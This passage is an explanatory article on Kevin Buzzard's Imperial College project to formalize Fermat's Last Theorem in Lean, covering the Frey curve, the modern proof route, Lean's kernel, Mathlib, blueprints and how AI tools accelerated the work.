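# Kevin Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem and its acceleration by AI

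## Fermat's Last Theorem, Lean and the Imperial College project

Since 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, has led a publicly funded project to rewrite a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as code that a program called Lean can check. In July 2026, 25 experts met in London to work on it with AI tools, and in one day the finished code doubled to more than 40,000 lines, according to 72news.ru's *Математики поручили искусственному интеллекту проверку великой теоремы Ферма*, a Russian summary of a New Scientist report. Buzzard responded that AI had become good enough to aim for something ten times better. In August another team finished a complete formal proof first. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how the company's AI model, Claude, wrote it in 11 days. The Imperial project continues because a formal proof was only part of Buzzard's goal.

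### The theorem and its proof

Fermat's Last Theorem states that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is a whole number greater than 2. When n = 2, it has infinitely many, such as 3² + 4² = 5². Pierre de Fermat wrote the theorem around 1637 in the margin of his copy of Diophantus's *Arithmetica*, adding that he had a marvellous proof which the margin was too narrow to hold. Mathematicians now think he almost certainly had no valid proof. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, gives the usual reason, which is that no one else managed to prove the theorem for 358 years.

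For most of that time, mathematicians worked on the theorem one exponent at a time. It is enough to prove it for n = 4 and the odd primes, because a solution for n = pr also gives one for p: the equation aᵖʳ + bᵖʳ = cᵖʳ is the same as (aʳ)ᵖ + (bʳ)ᵖ = (cʳ)ᵖ. Fermat proved the case n = 4. Euler proved n = 3, with a gap that Legendre filled, and in 1850 Ernst Kummer proved the theorem for a whole class of primes. By the early 1990s, according to the timeline in *Understanding Fermat's Last Theorem's Proofs* (Qiu, Sarathy et al., 2025), computer-assisted work had covered every n up to four million. A prize of 100,000 marks, announced in 1908, drew 621 wrong proofs in its first year.

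The successful proof is by contradiction. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5. These numbers define a curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), called the Frey curve. It is an elliptic curve, which roughly means that its equation sets y² equal to a cubic in x with three different roots. An elliptic curve is modular if a certain highly symmetric function, called a modular form, encodes how many solutions the curve's equation has modulo each prime. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that the Frey curve cannot be modular. Andrew Wiles then proved that every elliptic curve in a broad class, which includes the Frey curve, is modular. This contradicts Ribet's result, so the numbers a, b and c cannot exist.

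Wiles presented the argument in three lectures in June 1993. Two months into the review, a referee, Nick Katz, asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles spent a year trying to close it, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. He was close to giving up when he realized that an approach he had discarded would work. The 129-page proof was published in May 1995.

Hardly any number theorist doubts the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It was refereed, but probably a better reason for confidence is that specialists have since spent thirty years examining the method and generalizing it. The introduction to Imperial College London's *A Blueprint for Fermat's Last Theorem* credits refinements to Diamond, Fujiwara, Khare, Wintenberger, Skinner, Kisin and Taylor, among others. With that many people working on the method, a broken step ought to have shown up by now. Their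 work is not quite independent confirmation, since all the known proofs take broadly the same route, through elliptic curves and modular forms. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Buzzard puts his own confidence at 99.9% and that of most of his colleagues at 100%, and explains the difference by saying that formalization has made him more paranoid than most about the mathematical literature. He has some grounds for this, since the abstract of his May 2025 talk *Formalizing Fermat* mentions old mathematics in which the project had already found holes. None of them has threatened the theorem.

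### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians write proofs for other mathematicians, who can fill in the obvious steps and look up the references. Formalization means rewriting such a proof as code in which a computer can check every step, down to the axioms. Lean is one of several programs for this purpose; Coq, Isabelle and HOL Light are others. It is a programming language with the axioms of mathematics and the rules of logic built in, so that one can write both theorems and their proofs in it. Here is a very small theorem, the fact that two even numbers add up to an even number:

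```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Nat) : 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b) :=
  (Nat.mul_add 2 a b).symm
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces two arbitrary natural numbers a and b, and states the claim after the colon. The second line proves the claim with `Nat.mul_add`, the distributive law x(y + z) = xy + xz, which comes with Lean. Substituting 2, a and b for x, y and z gives 2(a + b) = 2a + 2b, and `.symm` swaps the two sides to give 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), as claimed.

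A computer can check this because every expression in Lean has a type. For example, `7` has type `Nat`, the natural numbers. A statement is also a type, and its proof is an expression of that type. The kernel, the small part of Lean that checks whether a proof is valid, works out the type of the expression after `:=` and compares it with the statement. Here they match. If the author had typed `Nat.mul_add 2 a a` by mistake, the expression would prove 2a + 2a = 2(a + a), the types would differ, and Lean would report an error.

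Few people write long proofs in this raw form. They use tactics, which are commands that build the expression for them, and increasingly they use AI. The kernel checks only the finished expression, so a mathematician can accept a Lean proof written by an AI system without trusting the system. But the kernel does not check whether the statement means what its author intended. Naskręcki (2026), in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture that treats the kernel as the only judge of a proof, warns that a proof can pass and still prove the wrong theorem. That risk is small for the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem itself, which involves only whole numbers and powers and is hardly longer than the example above. It is much larger for the thousands of definitions and intermediate results that the proof depends on.

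A proof under construction has holes in it, and Lean has a keyword for them:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Nat) : 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b) :=
  sorry
```

Lean accepts this with a warning, and other proofs can then use `sum_of_evens` as if it had been proved. The command `#print axioms` lists what a theorem assumes without proof, including any `sorry` it depends on. A theorem that doesn't depend on any `sorry` is called "sorry-free". The keyword is useful in a large project because a team can write down the main steps of an argument, check that they fit together, and fill in the proofs later in any order.

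Autoformalization is formalization done by an AI system from ordinary mathematical text. When Buzzard applied for his grant in 2023, it looked hard because training data was lacking. Language models could learn from billions of lines of Python on the internet but only millions of lines of Lean, and there was no large collection of ordinary mathematical statements paired with their Lean translations. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, slides from April 2026, Buzzard (2026) notes that both shortages remain but autoformalization has arrived anyway.

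### Mathlib and blueprints

People formalizing mathematics in Lean build on Mathlib, a shared library, rather than starting from the axioms each time. Human reviewers check proposed additions to it. In April 2026 it had about 2.25 million lines, written over eight and a half years. It covers most of an undergraduate degree and parts of several master's courses, including the definitions and basic properties of elliptic curves and modular forms, so the introduction to the Fermat blueprint likens the project to teaching a computer a graduate course. Buzzard estimates the full proof, with everything it depends on, at 2,000 to 3,000 pages, whereas formalization projects before 2023 typically covered a few hundred pages at most.

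The developers of Lean and Mathlib do not promise backwards compatibility because they are still learning how to improve the systems, so a project's contributors have to maintain even its earliest code until the project ends. Code inside Mathlib is safer because anyone who changes the library has to keep the rest of it working. This is a practical reason to move results into Mathlib early, apart from any wish to share them.

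A blueprint is a plan for a formal proof, written in ordinary mathematical language and divided into definitions, lemmas and theorems small enough to formalize one at a time. Software by the mathematician Patrick Massot turns the plan into web pages with a graph, in which each node is a statement, arrows show which statements depend on which, and colours show how far the work has got. A blue node is ready for somebody to take on as a small project. Very few people understand the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the blueprint lets others contribute lemmas to it.

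Buzzard's blueprint starts with Fermat's Last Theorem, whereas most blueprints end with their main theorem. He reduces the theorem to simpler statements and then reduces those. This order suits the project because the plan was to stop partway through these reductions.

### The grant and the people

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, funds the project. Buzzard writes on Xena that the grant is £1 million over five years. His *A Lean formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2023), a general account of the project written before the grant began, gives the start date as October 2024. Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, the description that accompanies the project's code, gives the end date as September 2029 and the grant number as EP/Y022904/1.

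Buzzard was a student of Taylor, who was a student of Wiles. Buzzard was a second-year graduate student when Wiles gave the 1993 lectures. He found the first completely incomprehensible and skipped the other two to go on holiday. Taylor planned the formal proof's route in discussions with Buzzard about what would be easy or hard to do in Lean. Andrew Yang, one of Buzzard's PhD students, has begun work on some of the most technical parts. Others who worked on the project in 2025 include Salvatore Mercuri, Matthew Jasper, Maddy Crim, William Coram and Yael Dillies.

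The project is open source, and its page on the Lean website welcomes contributors at all levels. In April 2026, however, Buzzard expected the remaining work to be so technical that contributors would probably have to be at least PhD students in number theory, though he also raised the possibility that a contributor could be a machine.

### Why formalize a proof that everyone accepts

Buzzard's April 2026 slides give four reasons for formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem. It tests what systems like Lean can do. It teaches Lean about the Langlands program, a web of conjectures that connects number theory with automorphic forms, the functions that generalize modular forms. It could make the proof interactive, so that readers can explore it. And part of him just wants to check that everything in the proof is OK, though he told the audience not to take this reason too seriously.

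The Langlands reason has the widest importance beyond the theorem itself. Fermat's Last Theorem has no applications, as Buzzard himself says, but the machinery built to attack it is in daily use, and the central questions of the Langlands program are still open. When Buzzard wrote his general account in December 2023, no theorem prover had definitions for many of the standard objects of modern number theory, so mathematicians could not even state many recent results in Lean, let alone prove them. The project needs those objects, so someone has to define them.

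That earlier account also gives two motives that are missing from the 2026 slides. The first was that Fermat's Last Theorem was the only theorem left to formalize on a list of 100 that the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk keeps as a benchmark. Claude's proof has since completed the list. The second was to help AI. Language models in 2023 reasoned poorly, and Buzzard hoped that a large body of new Lean code would serve as training data for systems that could assist with research mathematics. Models learned to write Lean before his project had produced much code for them to train on. He also wrote there that the AI tools of the day could not really help with formalization and that humans would do most of the work, but that he was curious how different things would be by September 2029.

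### What Buzzard promised the funder

The EPSRC funded Buzzard's proposal to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known by the end of the 1980s, rather than a complete formal proof. In Lean, this means proving that a list of those results implies the theorem. Unlike an ordinary `sorry`, the listed results are assumptions that nobody on the project has to come back and prove. Buzzard compares the task to formalizing the two papers from the 1990s, one by Wiles and one by Taylor and Wiles, without formalizing anything in their references. The papers total around 150 pages, which is only a rough guide to the scale because Taylor's route is a newer version of the argument. The goal was already ambitious in 2023. In April 2026 Buzzard was still confident of reaching it by 2029, but could not really see a path to formalizing the whole proof by then.

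Buzzard also committed to adding fundamental objects of modern number theory to Mathlib. He does this through pull requests, which are proposed changes that Mathlib's reviewers must approve. This work is separate from the reduction and sometimes takes time away from it. He spent most of 2025 on a joint effort to define a certain space of automorphic forms and prove that it is finite-dimensional. Mathematicians have known that result since the 1960s, so the rules of the reduction allowed him to assume it. He worked on the proof anyway because he thought some of its key objects belonged in Mathlib. By April 2026 the proof no longer contained any `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and the team was moving its main definitions and results into Mathlib.

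Finally, he promised a dynamic document in which people can explore the modern proof, and on Xena he calls this perhaps the most important item. He has in mind a blueprint whose nodes readers can open to see the argument behind them and then close again. The software could not yet do that in April 2026. The first two chapters of the blueprint's argument had separate, unconnected graphs.

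## Choosing what to prove and by which route

Buzzard first had to decide how much of the proof to formalize. A full proof would have meant thousands of pages, so he promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. In *On the ingredients for Fermat*, a talk to number theorists five months before the grant began, Buzzard (2024) called this the least he would do and said he was not claiming that the full proof would be ready within five years.

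Under this rule a theorem's date decides whether the project may assume it, however hard the theorem is. The main example is a theorem that Barry Mazur published in 1977. Its proof takes more than 100 pages of difficult geometry, and the project skips all of them. In Lean the finished reduction would look something like this, with invented names for the assumptions and only two of them shown:

```lean
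theorem flt_from_the_1980s
    (mazur : MazurTorsionTheorem) (fontaine : FontaineBound) :
    FermatLastTheorem :=
  sorry
```

The brackets hold the assumptions, and the project's task is to replace the `sorry` with a proof. If somebody later proves Mazur's theorem in Lean, they can supply that proof in place of `mazur` without changing anything else. Buzzard had written the statement of Mazur's theorem in Lean by April 2024, and he hoped that someone else would formalize the proof, perhaps with a grant of their own.

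Buzzard also had to choose which proof to formalize, and he picked a newer one over the 1995 proof. The two share the first half of the argument but differ in the second half, which is much harder.

### The Frey curve

The argument begins by reducing the theorem to exponent 4 and the odd primes, a step Mathlib already contains. Mathlib also has Fermat's proof for 4 and a proof for 3, which a team formalized at a conference in Luminy in March 2024, according to Imperial College London's *Towards a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, a version of the project's blueprint. That leaves the prime exponents p ≥ 5.

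Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for such a prime p. Dividing out common factors leaves three numbers of which no two share a prime factor, so exactly one is even. Since p is odd, one can move minus signs through the powers and rearrange the equation so that b is the even number. For instance, if c is even, the equation becomes aᵖ + (−c)ᵖ = (−b)ᵖ, with the even number in the middle. Now a is odd. If it leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, changing the sign of all three numbers makes the remainder 3. The blueprint calls the result a Frey package.

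The package defines the Frey curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). Yves Hellegouarch studied this curve in his 1972 thesis but didn't make much progress on Fermat's Last Theorem. In 1984 Gerhard Frey suggested that the curve could not be modular. This linked the theorem to the conjecture that all elliptic curves are modular, but nobody expected a proof of that conjecture any time soon. Mathematicians took the link as evidence of how hard the conjecture must be, according to MIT's *18.783 Elliptic Curves Lecture #25* (2022).

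One can see what is odd about the curve from its discriminant, a number that measures how close the roots of the cubic are to coinciding. For a curve of this form it is 16 times the product of the squared differences between the roots. The roots are 0, aᵖ and −bᵖ. Two of the differences are aᵖ and bᵖ, and the remaining one is aᵖ + bᵖ, which equals cᵖ because a, b and c are a counterexample. So the discriminant is 16(abc)²ᵖ. A change of variables can shrink the discriminant while leaving the curve essentially the same. Here the conditions on a and b make it possible to remove a factor of 2¹², which gives the smallest possible value, the minimal discriminant:

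2⁻⁸(abc)²ᵖ

Every odd prime in this number appears to a power divisible by p. An ordinary elliptic curve has no reason to behave like that.

The minimal discriminant is also enormous compared with the conductor, another number attached to the curve. Two roots of the Frey cubic coincide modulo some primes, but all three never do. A curve that behaves this way at every prime is semistable, and its conductor is the product of the primes where roots coincide, each taken once. If p is 101 and 3 divides a exactly once, then 3 appears once in the conductor and 202 times in the minimal discriminant. A conjecture of Lucien Szpiro implies that the minimal discriminant can't grow much faster than the sixth power of the conductor. The Frey curve's minimal discriminant is at least the conductor to the power 2p, divided by 256, so for large p the curve would contradict the conjecture. This was a reason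 to doubt that the curve exists, but not a proof, because the conjecture was unproved. Mathematicians in the 1980s could instead use the divisibility by p, through the curve's Galois representation.

### The mod p Galois representation

The points of an elliptic curve form a group, in which three points on a line add up to zero. The p-torsion points are those for which p copies add up to zero. There are p² of them if the coordinates can be any algebraic numbers (roots of polynomials with rational coefficients). One can choose two of them, P and Q, so that every p-torsion point is mP + nQ for some whole numbers m and n modulo p, which makes the p-torsion a two-dimensional space.

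The algebraic numbers have symmetries, which are ways of permuting them that respect addition and multiplication. Some swap √2 with −√2. Since the curve's equation has rational coefficients, every symmetry sends p-torsion points to p-torsion points, and one can write its effect on these points as a 2 × 2 matrix of whole numbers modulo p. The rule that assigns each symmetry its matrix is the curve's mod p Galois representation.

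The representation contains much information about the curve. For all but finitely many primes q, it assigns a matrix to a special kind of symmetry called the Frobenius at q. Modulo p, the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries equals q + 1 minus the number of points on the curve modulo q. A modular form encodes the same counts, so one can ask whether a representation is modular without mentioning a curve.

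The divisibility by p affects ramification. A prime ramifies in a field of algebraic numbers if it has a repeated factor there. For example, 5 ramifies in any such field that contains √5, because 5 = √5 × √5. A Galois representation ramifies at a prime if that prime ramifies in the associated field, which here is generated by the coordinates of the p-torsion points. One would expect the representation to ramify at p and at every prime that divides the minimal discriminant.

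If an odd prime q other than p divides abc, a theory due to John Tate describes the curve near q by a single number t, and the p-torsion points come from the pth roots of 1 and a pth root of t. The power of q in t equals its power in the minimal discriminant, which is a multiple of p. The pth root of that part of t is therefore an ordinary power of q, and q does not ramify. If q appeared in t just once, taking the pth root would make it ramify, just as taking the square root of 5 makes 5 ramify. The only ramification left is at 2 and p, and Buzzard notes that it is mild at both. At p the representation is flat, meaning it comes from a finite flat group scheme, a family of finite groups defined by polynomial equations that behaves well at p.

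Having so little ramification is a reason to doubt that the representation can exist. Hermann Minkowski proved that the rational numbers are the only number field in which no prime ramifies, and the blueprint presents this as a toy version of the argument it will use. The full argument depends on whether the representation is reducible, meaning that every matrix maps the same line in the two-dimensional space to itself, or irreducible, meaning that there is no such line. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that a counterexample would produce a Frey representation that is both reducible and irreducible, so no counterexample can exist.

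### Mazur's theorem and the irreducible half

Mazur's 1977 theorem implies that an elliptic curve over the rational numbers has at most 16 rational torsion points, which are points with rational coordinates that give zero when added to themselves some number of times. The blueprint cites a paper by Jean-Pierre Serre for the rest of the proof that the Frey representation is irreducible. In outline, if the representation were reducible, the Frey curve or a close relative of it would have a rational point of order p. Both curves also have four rational points that give zero when doubled, counting zero itself, because all three roots of the Frey cubic are rational. One of the curves would therefore have at least 4p rational torsion points. Since p is at least 5, that is at least 20, which exceeds the limit of 16.

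The MIT lecture instead uses a theorem that Mazur published in 1978, which rules out a reducible representation for all but 12 primes. The largest of those 12 is 163, and mathematicians had proved Fermat's Last Theorem for exponents up to 163 long before 1978.

Buzzard knows of no proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that avoids Mazur's work, so switching routes would not have removed the need for it. He planned to start on it himself only after the modularity lifting theorem, which he expected to take several years, and only if nobody else had begun. The project therefore assumes that the representation is irreducible and has to prove that it is reducible, which is the step where the routes diverge.

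### The 1995 route

Wiles worked through the curve. The broad class of elliptic curves that he proved to be modular consists of the semistable ones.

Wiles's main tool was a modularity lifting theorem. For a prime ℓ, the points of order ℓ on a curve give matrices modulo ℓ, the points of order ℓ² give matrices modulo ℓ², and so on. Together these make up the ℓ-adic representation, which lifts the mod ℓ one and determines the curve's point counts exactly. The theorem shows, under certain conditions, that if the mod ℓ representation is modular, then so is the ℓ-adic one, and hence so is the curve. So Wiles needed a prime ℓ for which he already knew the mod ℓ representation was modular.

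That prime was 3. Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell had proved that the mod 3 representation of an elliptic curve is modular if it is irreducible. Their theorem depends on the group of invertible 2 × 2 matrices modulo 3 being solvable, which roughly means that one can build it in stages from commutative groups. The corresponding group is not solvable for any larger prime.

For some semistable curves, however, the mod 3 representation is reducible. Wiles dealt with these by switching to 5:

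1. No semistable curve has reducible representations at both 3 and 5. Curves that do correspond to rational points on a particular modular curve, which has only eight. Four of the eight do not represent elliptic curves at all, and the other four represent curves that are not semistable. So the mod 5 representation is irreducible.
2. There is another semistable curve with the same mod 5 representation whose mod 3 representation is irreducible.
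3. This other curve is modular, by the argument at 3, so its mod 5 representation is modular too.
4. The original curve has the same mod 5 representation. The lifting theorem at 5 now shows that the original curve is modular.

The Frey curve, then, comes from a modular form of weight 2 whose level is the curve's conductor. If the curve's mod p representation is irreducible, Ribet's level-lowering theorem gives another form with the same mod p representation and a smaller level. The theorem removes from the level each prime that appears once in the conductor and to a power divisible by p in the minimal discriminant. For the Frey curve, this removes every odd prime, so the new form has level 2. But the new form must be a nonzero cusp form, and there are none of weight 2 and level 2.

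### The modern route

Chandrashekhar Khare and Jean-Pierre Wintenberger found a different way to reach the contradiction while proving a conjecture of Serre's, which predicts that every irreducible mod p representation satisfying one simple condition is modular. They completed that proof in 2008. Ribet explains the difference in *The modularity of some mod p Galois representations*, an abstract about their early work and Luis Dieulefait's. Wiles proved that the mod p representation was modular by proving that the curve was, whereas the newer method works on the representation directly, without using the curve it came from.

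The project's version depends on a definition from the next chapter of Imperial College London's *Towards a Lean proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*. For a prime p of at least 3, a two-dimensional representation, either mod p or p-adic, is "hardly ramified" if it satisfies four conditions:

- The determinant of each matrix is the number that describes how the symmetry acts on roots of unity (the cyclotomic character).
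- It is unramified at every prime except 2 and p.
- At 2 it is reducible, and the one-dimensional quotient is unramified and has trivial square.
- It is flat at p.

Number theorists already knew in the 1980s that the Frey representation satisfies all four conditions, so it is enough to prove that every hardly ramified mod p representation is reducible. The rest of the proof does not use the Frey curve.

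Suppose that a hardly ramified mod p representation is irreducible. The blueprint derives a contradiction from three theorems. The first, the lifting step, shows that the representation has a p-adic lift which is also hardly ramified. The second places this lift in a compatible family, which contains hardly ramified ℓ-adic representations for every odd prime ℓ. Compatible means that, at almost every prime q, the Frobenius matrices of all members have the same characteristic polynomial. The third classifies the hardly ramified 3-adic representations and shows that the polynomial for a 3-adic member is (X − 1)(X − q). By compatibility, the original representation has the same polynomials mod p, and by the Brauer–Nesbitt theorem it is therefore reducible.

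The classification at 3 is by far the easiest of the three, and it uses work by Jean-Marc Fontaine from the 1980s. One reduces the 3-adic representation modulo 3 and looks at the number field that the result determines. If this field has degree n and discriminant D, the nth root of D measures its ramification. Fontaine's estimate limits the contribution of the prime 3 to less than 3^(3/2), and the prime 2 contributes at most 2^(2/3), so the root is less than their product, which is about 8.248. In *Notes on the proof of FLT which is being formalized*, a post on the project's forum, Buzzard (2025) says the project needs to know that a Galois extension of the rational numbers for which this root is below 8.25 has degree below 18. That is too small for an irreducible representation of this kind. The bound is old enough for the project to assume, but the only reference he knew for it was a set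 of tables that Francisco Diaz y Diaz published in 1980, and as far as he could remember they came without a proof.

The other two theorems are much deeper. They depend on potential modularity, which means that the representation becomes modular when restricted to the symmetries that fix some larger field F. This field must be totally real, meaning that every copy of it inside the complex numbers consists of real numbers. *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, another version of the project's plan, gives the strategy. A theorem that Laurent Moret-Bailly published in 1989 makes it possible to find F and an elliptic curve over F whose p-torsion gives the restricted representation. For some other prime ℓ, the curve's ℓ-torsion gives a representation of a simple type already known to be modular. The modularity lifting theorem at ℓ then shows that the curve is modular, so its p-torsion is modular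 too.

This is much like Wiles's switch from 3 to 5, where an extra curve also carries modularity from one prime to another. Wiles could find his curve over the rational numbers, but here the curve may exist only over a large field F, so this step gives modularity only over F. Khare and Wintenberger's method then produces the p-adic lift, and applying the modularity lifting theorem again, this time at p, shows that the lift is modular over F. A trick of Taylor's, based on Richard Brauer's theorem about building representations from simpler ones, then yields the compatible family over the rational numbers.

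### The modularity lifting theorem

The modularity lifting theorem is the centre of what the project has to prove because, according to the blueprint, everything else in the argument for potential modularity dates from the 1980s or earlier. The theorem applies to a prime p of at least 5, a totally real field F of even degree in which p does not ramify, and a finite set S of primes of F that do not divide p. It concerns two-dimensional representations of the symmetries that fix F, with conditions much like those for hardly ramified ones: the determinant is the cyclotomic character, the representation is flat at p and ramifies only at p and in S, and the ramification in S is of a restricted kind. If a mod p representation of this sort is modular and stays irreducible even after one adds the pth roots of 1 to F, then every p-adic lift of it that meets the same conditions is also modular.

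The proof first uses a trick of Chris Skinner and Wiles to replace F with a larger field in which the unwanted ramification disappears. The method of Taylor and Wiles, with later refinements by Mark Kisin and others, then applies in this minimal case. Returning to F requires cyclic base change, which relates automorphic forms over a field to those over certain larger fields. The proof of cyclic base change uses hard analysis, but the theorem is old enough for the project to assume.

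Taylor and Wiles compared a ring R, which parametrizes all the lifts that meet the conditions, with a ring T, which comes from modular forms. If R = T, every such lift is modular. Buzzard wrote in his 2025 notes that his project needs only a weaker statement, equality "up to torsion", and that Andrew Yang had already formalized a version of it for the minimal case. The blueprint describes the full theorem as very far from something the team could even state in Lean, because many of the definitions were missing.

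### Why Buzzard chose the modern route

Here are the main differences between the routes:

| | 1995 route | Modern route |
|---|---|---|
| What becomes modular | The Frey curve, over the rational numbers | The mod p representation, over a larger field |
| Where modularity starts | The Langlands–Tunnell theorem at 3, with a switch to 5 | An extra elliptic curve found with Moret-Bailly's theorem |
| Forms in the lifting theorem | Classical modular forms | Automorphic forms on quaternion algebras |
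| How unwanted primes go away | Ribet's level-lowering theorem | The Skinner–Wiles trick and cyclic base change |
| Final contradiction | No suitable forms of weight 2 and level 2 | The classification at 3 |
| Mazur's theorem | Needed | Needed |

Buzzard asked Taylor for the cleanest proof available in the 2020s, "ideally with as little analysis as possible", and the modern route is based on Taylor's reply. Mathlib had been more successful in algebra than in analysis, for reasons Buzzard did not fully understand. He also preferred algebra, and wrote that he started the project partly because he would enjoy running it.

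The automorphic forms in this route suit that preference because one can define them with algebra alone. A classical modular form is a function of a complex variable, so its definition involves analysis. The project instead uses forms on a totally definite quaternion algebra, a four-dimensional number system like Hamilton's quaternions, in which the order of multiplication matters. With the weight and level fixed, such a form is just a function on a finite set, in effect a finite list of complex numbers.

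The theorems about these forms still require analysis. Besides cyclic base change, the project needs the Jacquet–Langlands correspondence, which translates between forms on quaternion algebras and forms on 2 × 2 matrices, and "multiplicity one" theorems, which show that certain numerical data determine a form. Attaching a Galois representation to a form requires the geometry of Shimura varieties, higher-dimensional relatives of modular curves. Number theorists knew all of this in the 1980s, so Buzzard intended to state the results without proving them.

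It isn't obvious, though, that the modern route saves any work in the promised reduction. The project could have assumed both the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, from around 1980, and Ribet's theorem, proved in 1986, so avoiding them saves work only for someone who wants to prove everything. The modern route also requires the project to prove results from this century. Its main advantages are that the algebra suits Lean and that the definitions will be useful for current research in the Langlands program.

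The modern route also lacked a textbook. In April 2024 Buzzard said that no written reference for it existed. He had a private 14-page plan from his discussions with Taylor, which he intended to turn gradually into a blueprint. In early 2025 Taylor taught a graduate course on the approach at Stanford, and a student, Daniel Kim, put his notes online with a warning that they were unrefereed. Even the modularity lifting theorem is hard to find in the form the project needs. The blueprint cites two versions from 2006, by Taylor and by Toby Gee, each with a slightly stronger assumption, and says that experts have long known how to get the required one. Number theorists normally accept this, but a Lean proof needs the missing argument in full. By contrast, the 1995 route had a full exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor, and Claude later followed it.

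It is therefore imprecise to say that the project is formalizing Wiles's proof. Buzzard compared the task to formalizing Wiles's paper without the references, but immediately added that he was not taking Wiles's route. The project keeps the Frey curve, the idea of modularity lifting and the Taylor–Wiles method. But it doesn't prove that the Frey curve is modular over the rational numbers, or Wiles's main theorem, that every semistable elliptic curve is modular.

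### The 2026 lectures and the blueprint

Buzzard spent part of 2026 writing out the argument. From January he lectured on it at Imperial College through the EPSRC's Taught Course Centre, which let people at Bristol, Bath, Swansea, Warwick and Oxford register to watch. In *course notes*, a thread on the project's forum, Buzzard (2026) described the course as about mathematics rather than Lean, "but certainly Lean-inspired". He posted the lecture notes alongside the project's code. When a reader asked in February whether the first two lectures contained anything to formalize, he thought not, but said the course would soon reach material that did.

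The aim of the course was to settle the exact list of assumptions and write out the proof from them in detail. Buzzard reported in Exeter that by April the course had reduced Fermat's Last Theorem to statements from the 1980s plus the modularity lifting theorem, and that he had seen nothing that particularly worried him. He planned three more technical lectures to prove the lifting theorem on paper. Then he or Yang would start on the formal proof.

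He then wanted to turn the argument into what he calls a top-down blueprint. Its first graph breaks Fermat's Last Theorem into two statements about the Frey representation: that it is irreducible, which follows from Mazur's theorem, and that it is reducible, which is the part credited to Wiles, Taylor and Ribet. Both nodes are blue, meaning they are ready to work on, but the project intends to assume the first and prove the second. The colour doesn't show this, so a volunteer who picked the Mazur node could spend years on a proof that the reduction does not require. The next graph breaks the reducibility claim into the lifting step, the compatible family and the classification at 3.

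When work starts from the top, the hardest parts of the plan can stay vague for a long time. In April 2026 Buzzard hoped that by the end of the year a blueprint would clearly explain the whole reduction. The overview chapter in *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* is sketchy, by its own account, because there was little point in adding detail about objects that the team could not yet define in Lean. The first target is therefore to state the modularity lifting theorem, with the proof to follow.

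## Writing the definitions the proof needs

Stating the modularity lifting theorem in Lean requires defining objects that Mathlib lacked when the project began. Lean can check whether a proof of a given statement is correct, but it can check only that a definition is well-typed, not that it describes the intended object. If a definition describes the wrong object, Lean still accepts it, and every theorem that uses it is about the wrong object.

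Here is an invented example. Someone wants to define prime numbers and prove Bertrand's postulate, which states that for every positive whole number n there is a prime greater than n and no greater than 2n:

```lean
def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  n > 1 ∧ ∀ d : Nat, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d ≤ n

theorem bertrand (n : Nat) (hn : n > 0) :
    ∃ p, n < p ∧ p ≤ 2 * n ∧ IsPrime p :=
  ⟨n + 1, by omega, by omega, by omega,
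    fun d hd => Or.inr (Nat.le_of_dvd (by omega) hd)⟩
```

Every divisor d of a prime number n is either 1 or n, but this definition says `d ≤ n` instead of `d = n`. Since a divisor of a positive number is never larger than the number, every number above 1 counts as prime, and the proof can take p to be n + 1. The real theorem needs a serious argument, which Pafnuty Chebyshev found around 1850, but this version has a two-line proof, and `#print axioms` lists no `sorry`.

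If a definition of prime numbers made 4 prime, somebody would soon notice. Mistakes in advanced definitions are harder to spot, and experts make them too. In *Formalizing Zeta and L-Functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) give an example from Loeffler's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. The function has no value at 1. In Lean it is more convenient if functions have values everywhere, so Mathlib fills such gaps with arbitrary "junk" values; for example, 1/0 is 0. Nobody chose the zeta function's value at 1. It resulted from junk values earlier in the construction, and Loeffler forgot to exclude that point from his statement. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the value happened to be 0, the formal Riemann hypothesis would be trivially false. A delicate calculation showed that it is about −0.98, so the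 mistake luckily did no harm. Loeffler and Stoll warn that an AI system could "prove" or "disprove" a conjecture through an oversight of this kind.

The harm a wrong definition does depends on where it appears. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem involves only whole numbers, so if the kernel accepts a complete proof, the theorem is true even if some definition in the middle does not mean what its name suggests. The reduction to results from the 1980s is more vulnerable because its assumptions are about advanced objects. If a wrong definition made one of those assumptions false, anything would follow from it, including Fermat's Last Theorem, and the kernel would accept a reduction that proved nothing about the theorem. Buzzard also wants other people to use the definitions for the Langlands program, which requires them to be correct.

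A definition can also be correct but awkward to use. Its author has to decide how general to make it, choose among several equivalent forms, and then prove the basic facts that other people will need. Buzzard points out that defining the natural numbers takes a couple of lines in Lean, whereas defining a Riemannian manifold, a curved space on which one can measure lengths, took many months of thought, experiment and review.

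Another of Buzzard's examples shows how long definitions can take to formalize. Schmitt (2025), in *AI-discovered proof on psi-integrals (with Lean formalizat.)*, asked the Lean forum for comments on a proof that AI had helped formalize, and the discussion turned to definitions. Buzzard recalled a challenge from the mathematician Peter Scholze to formalize a technical theorem about objects called Ext groups, which Lean did not have at the time. Fewer than ten lines of the written proof reduced the theorem to a concrete statement about undergraduate-level objects, and the proof of that statement took about eight pages. The Lean community formalized the eight pages in six months, but the reduction took more than a year.

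### The 2025 theorem on automorphic forms

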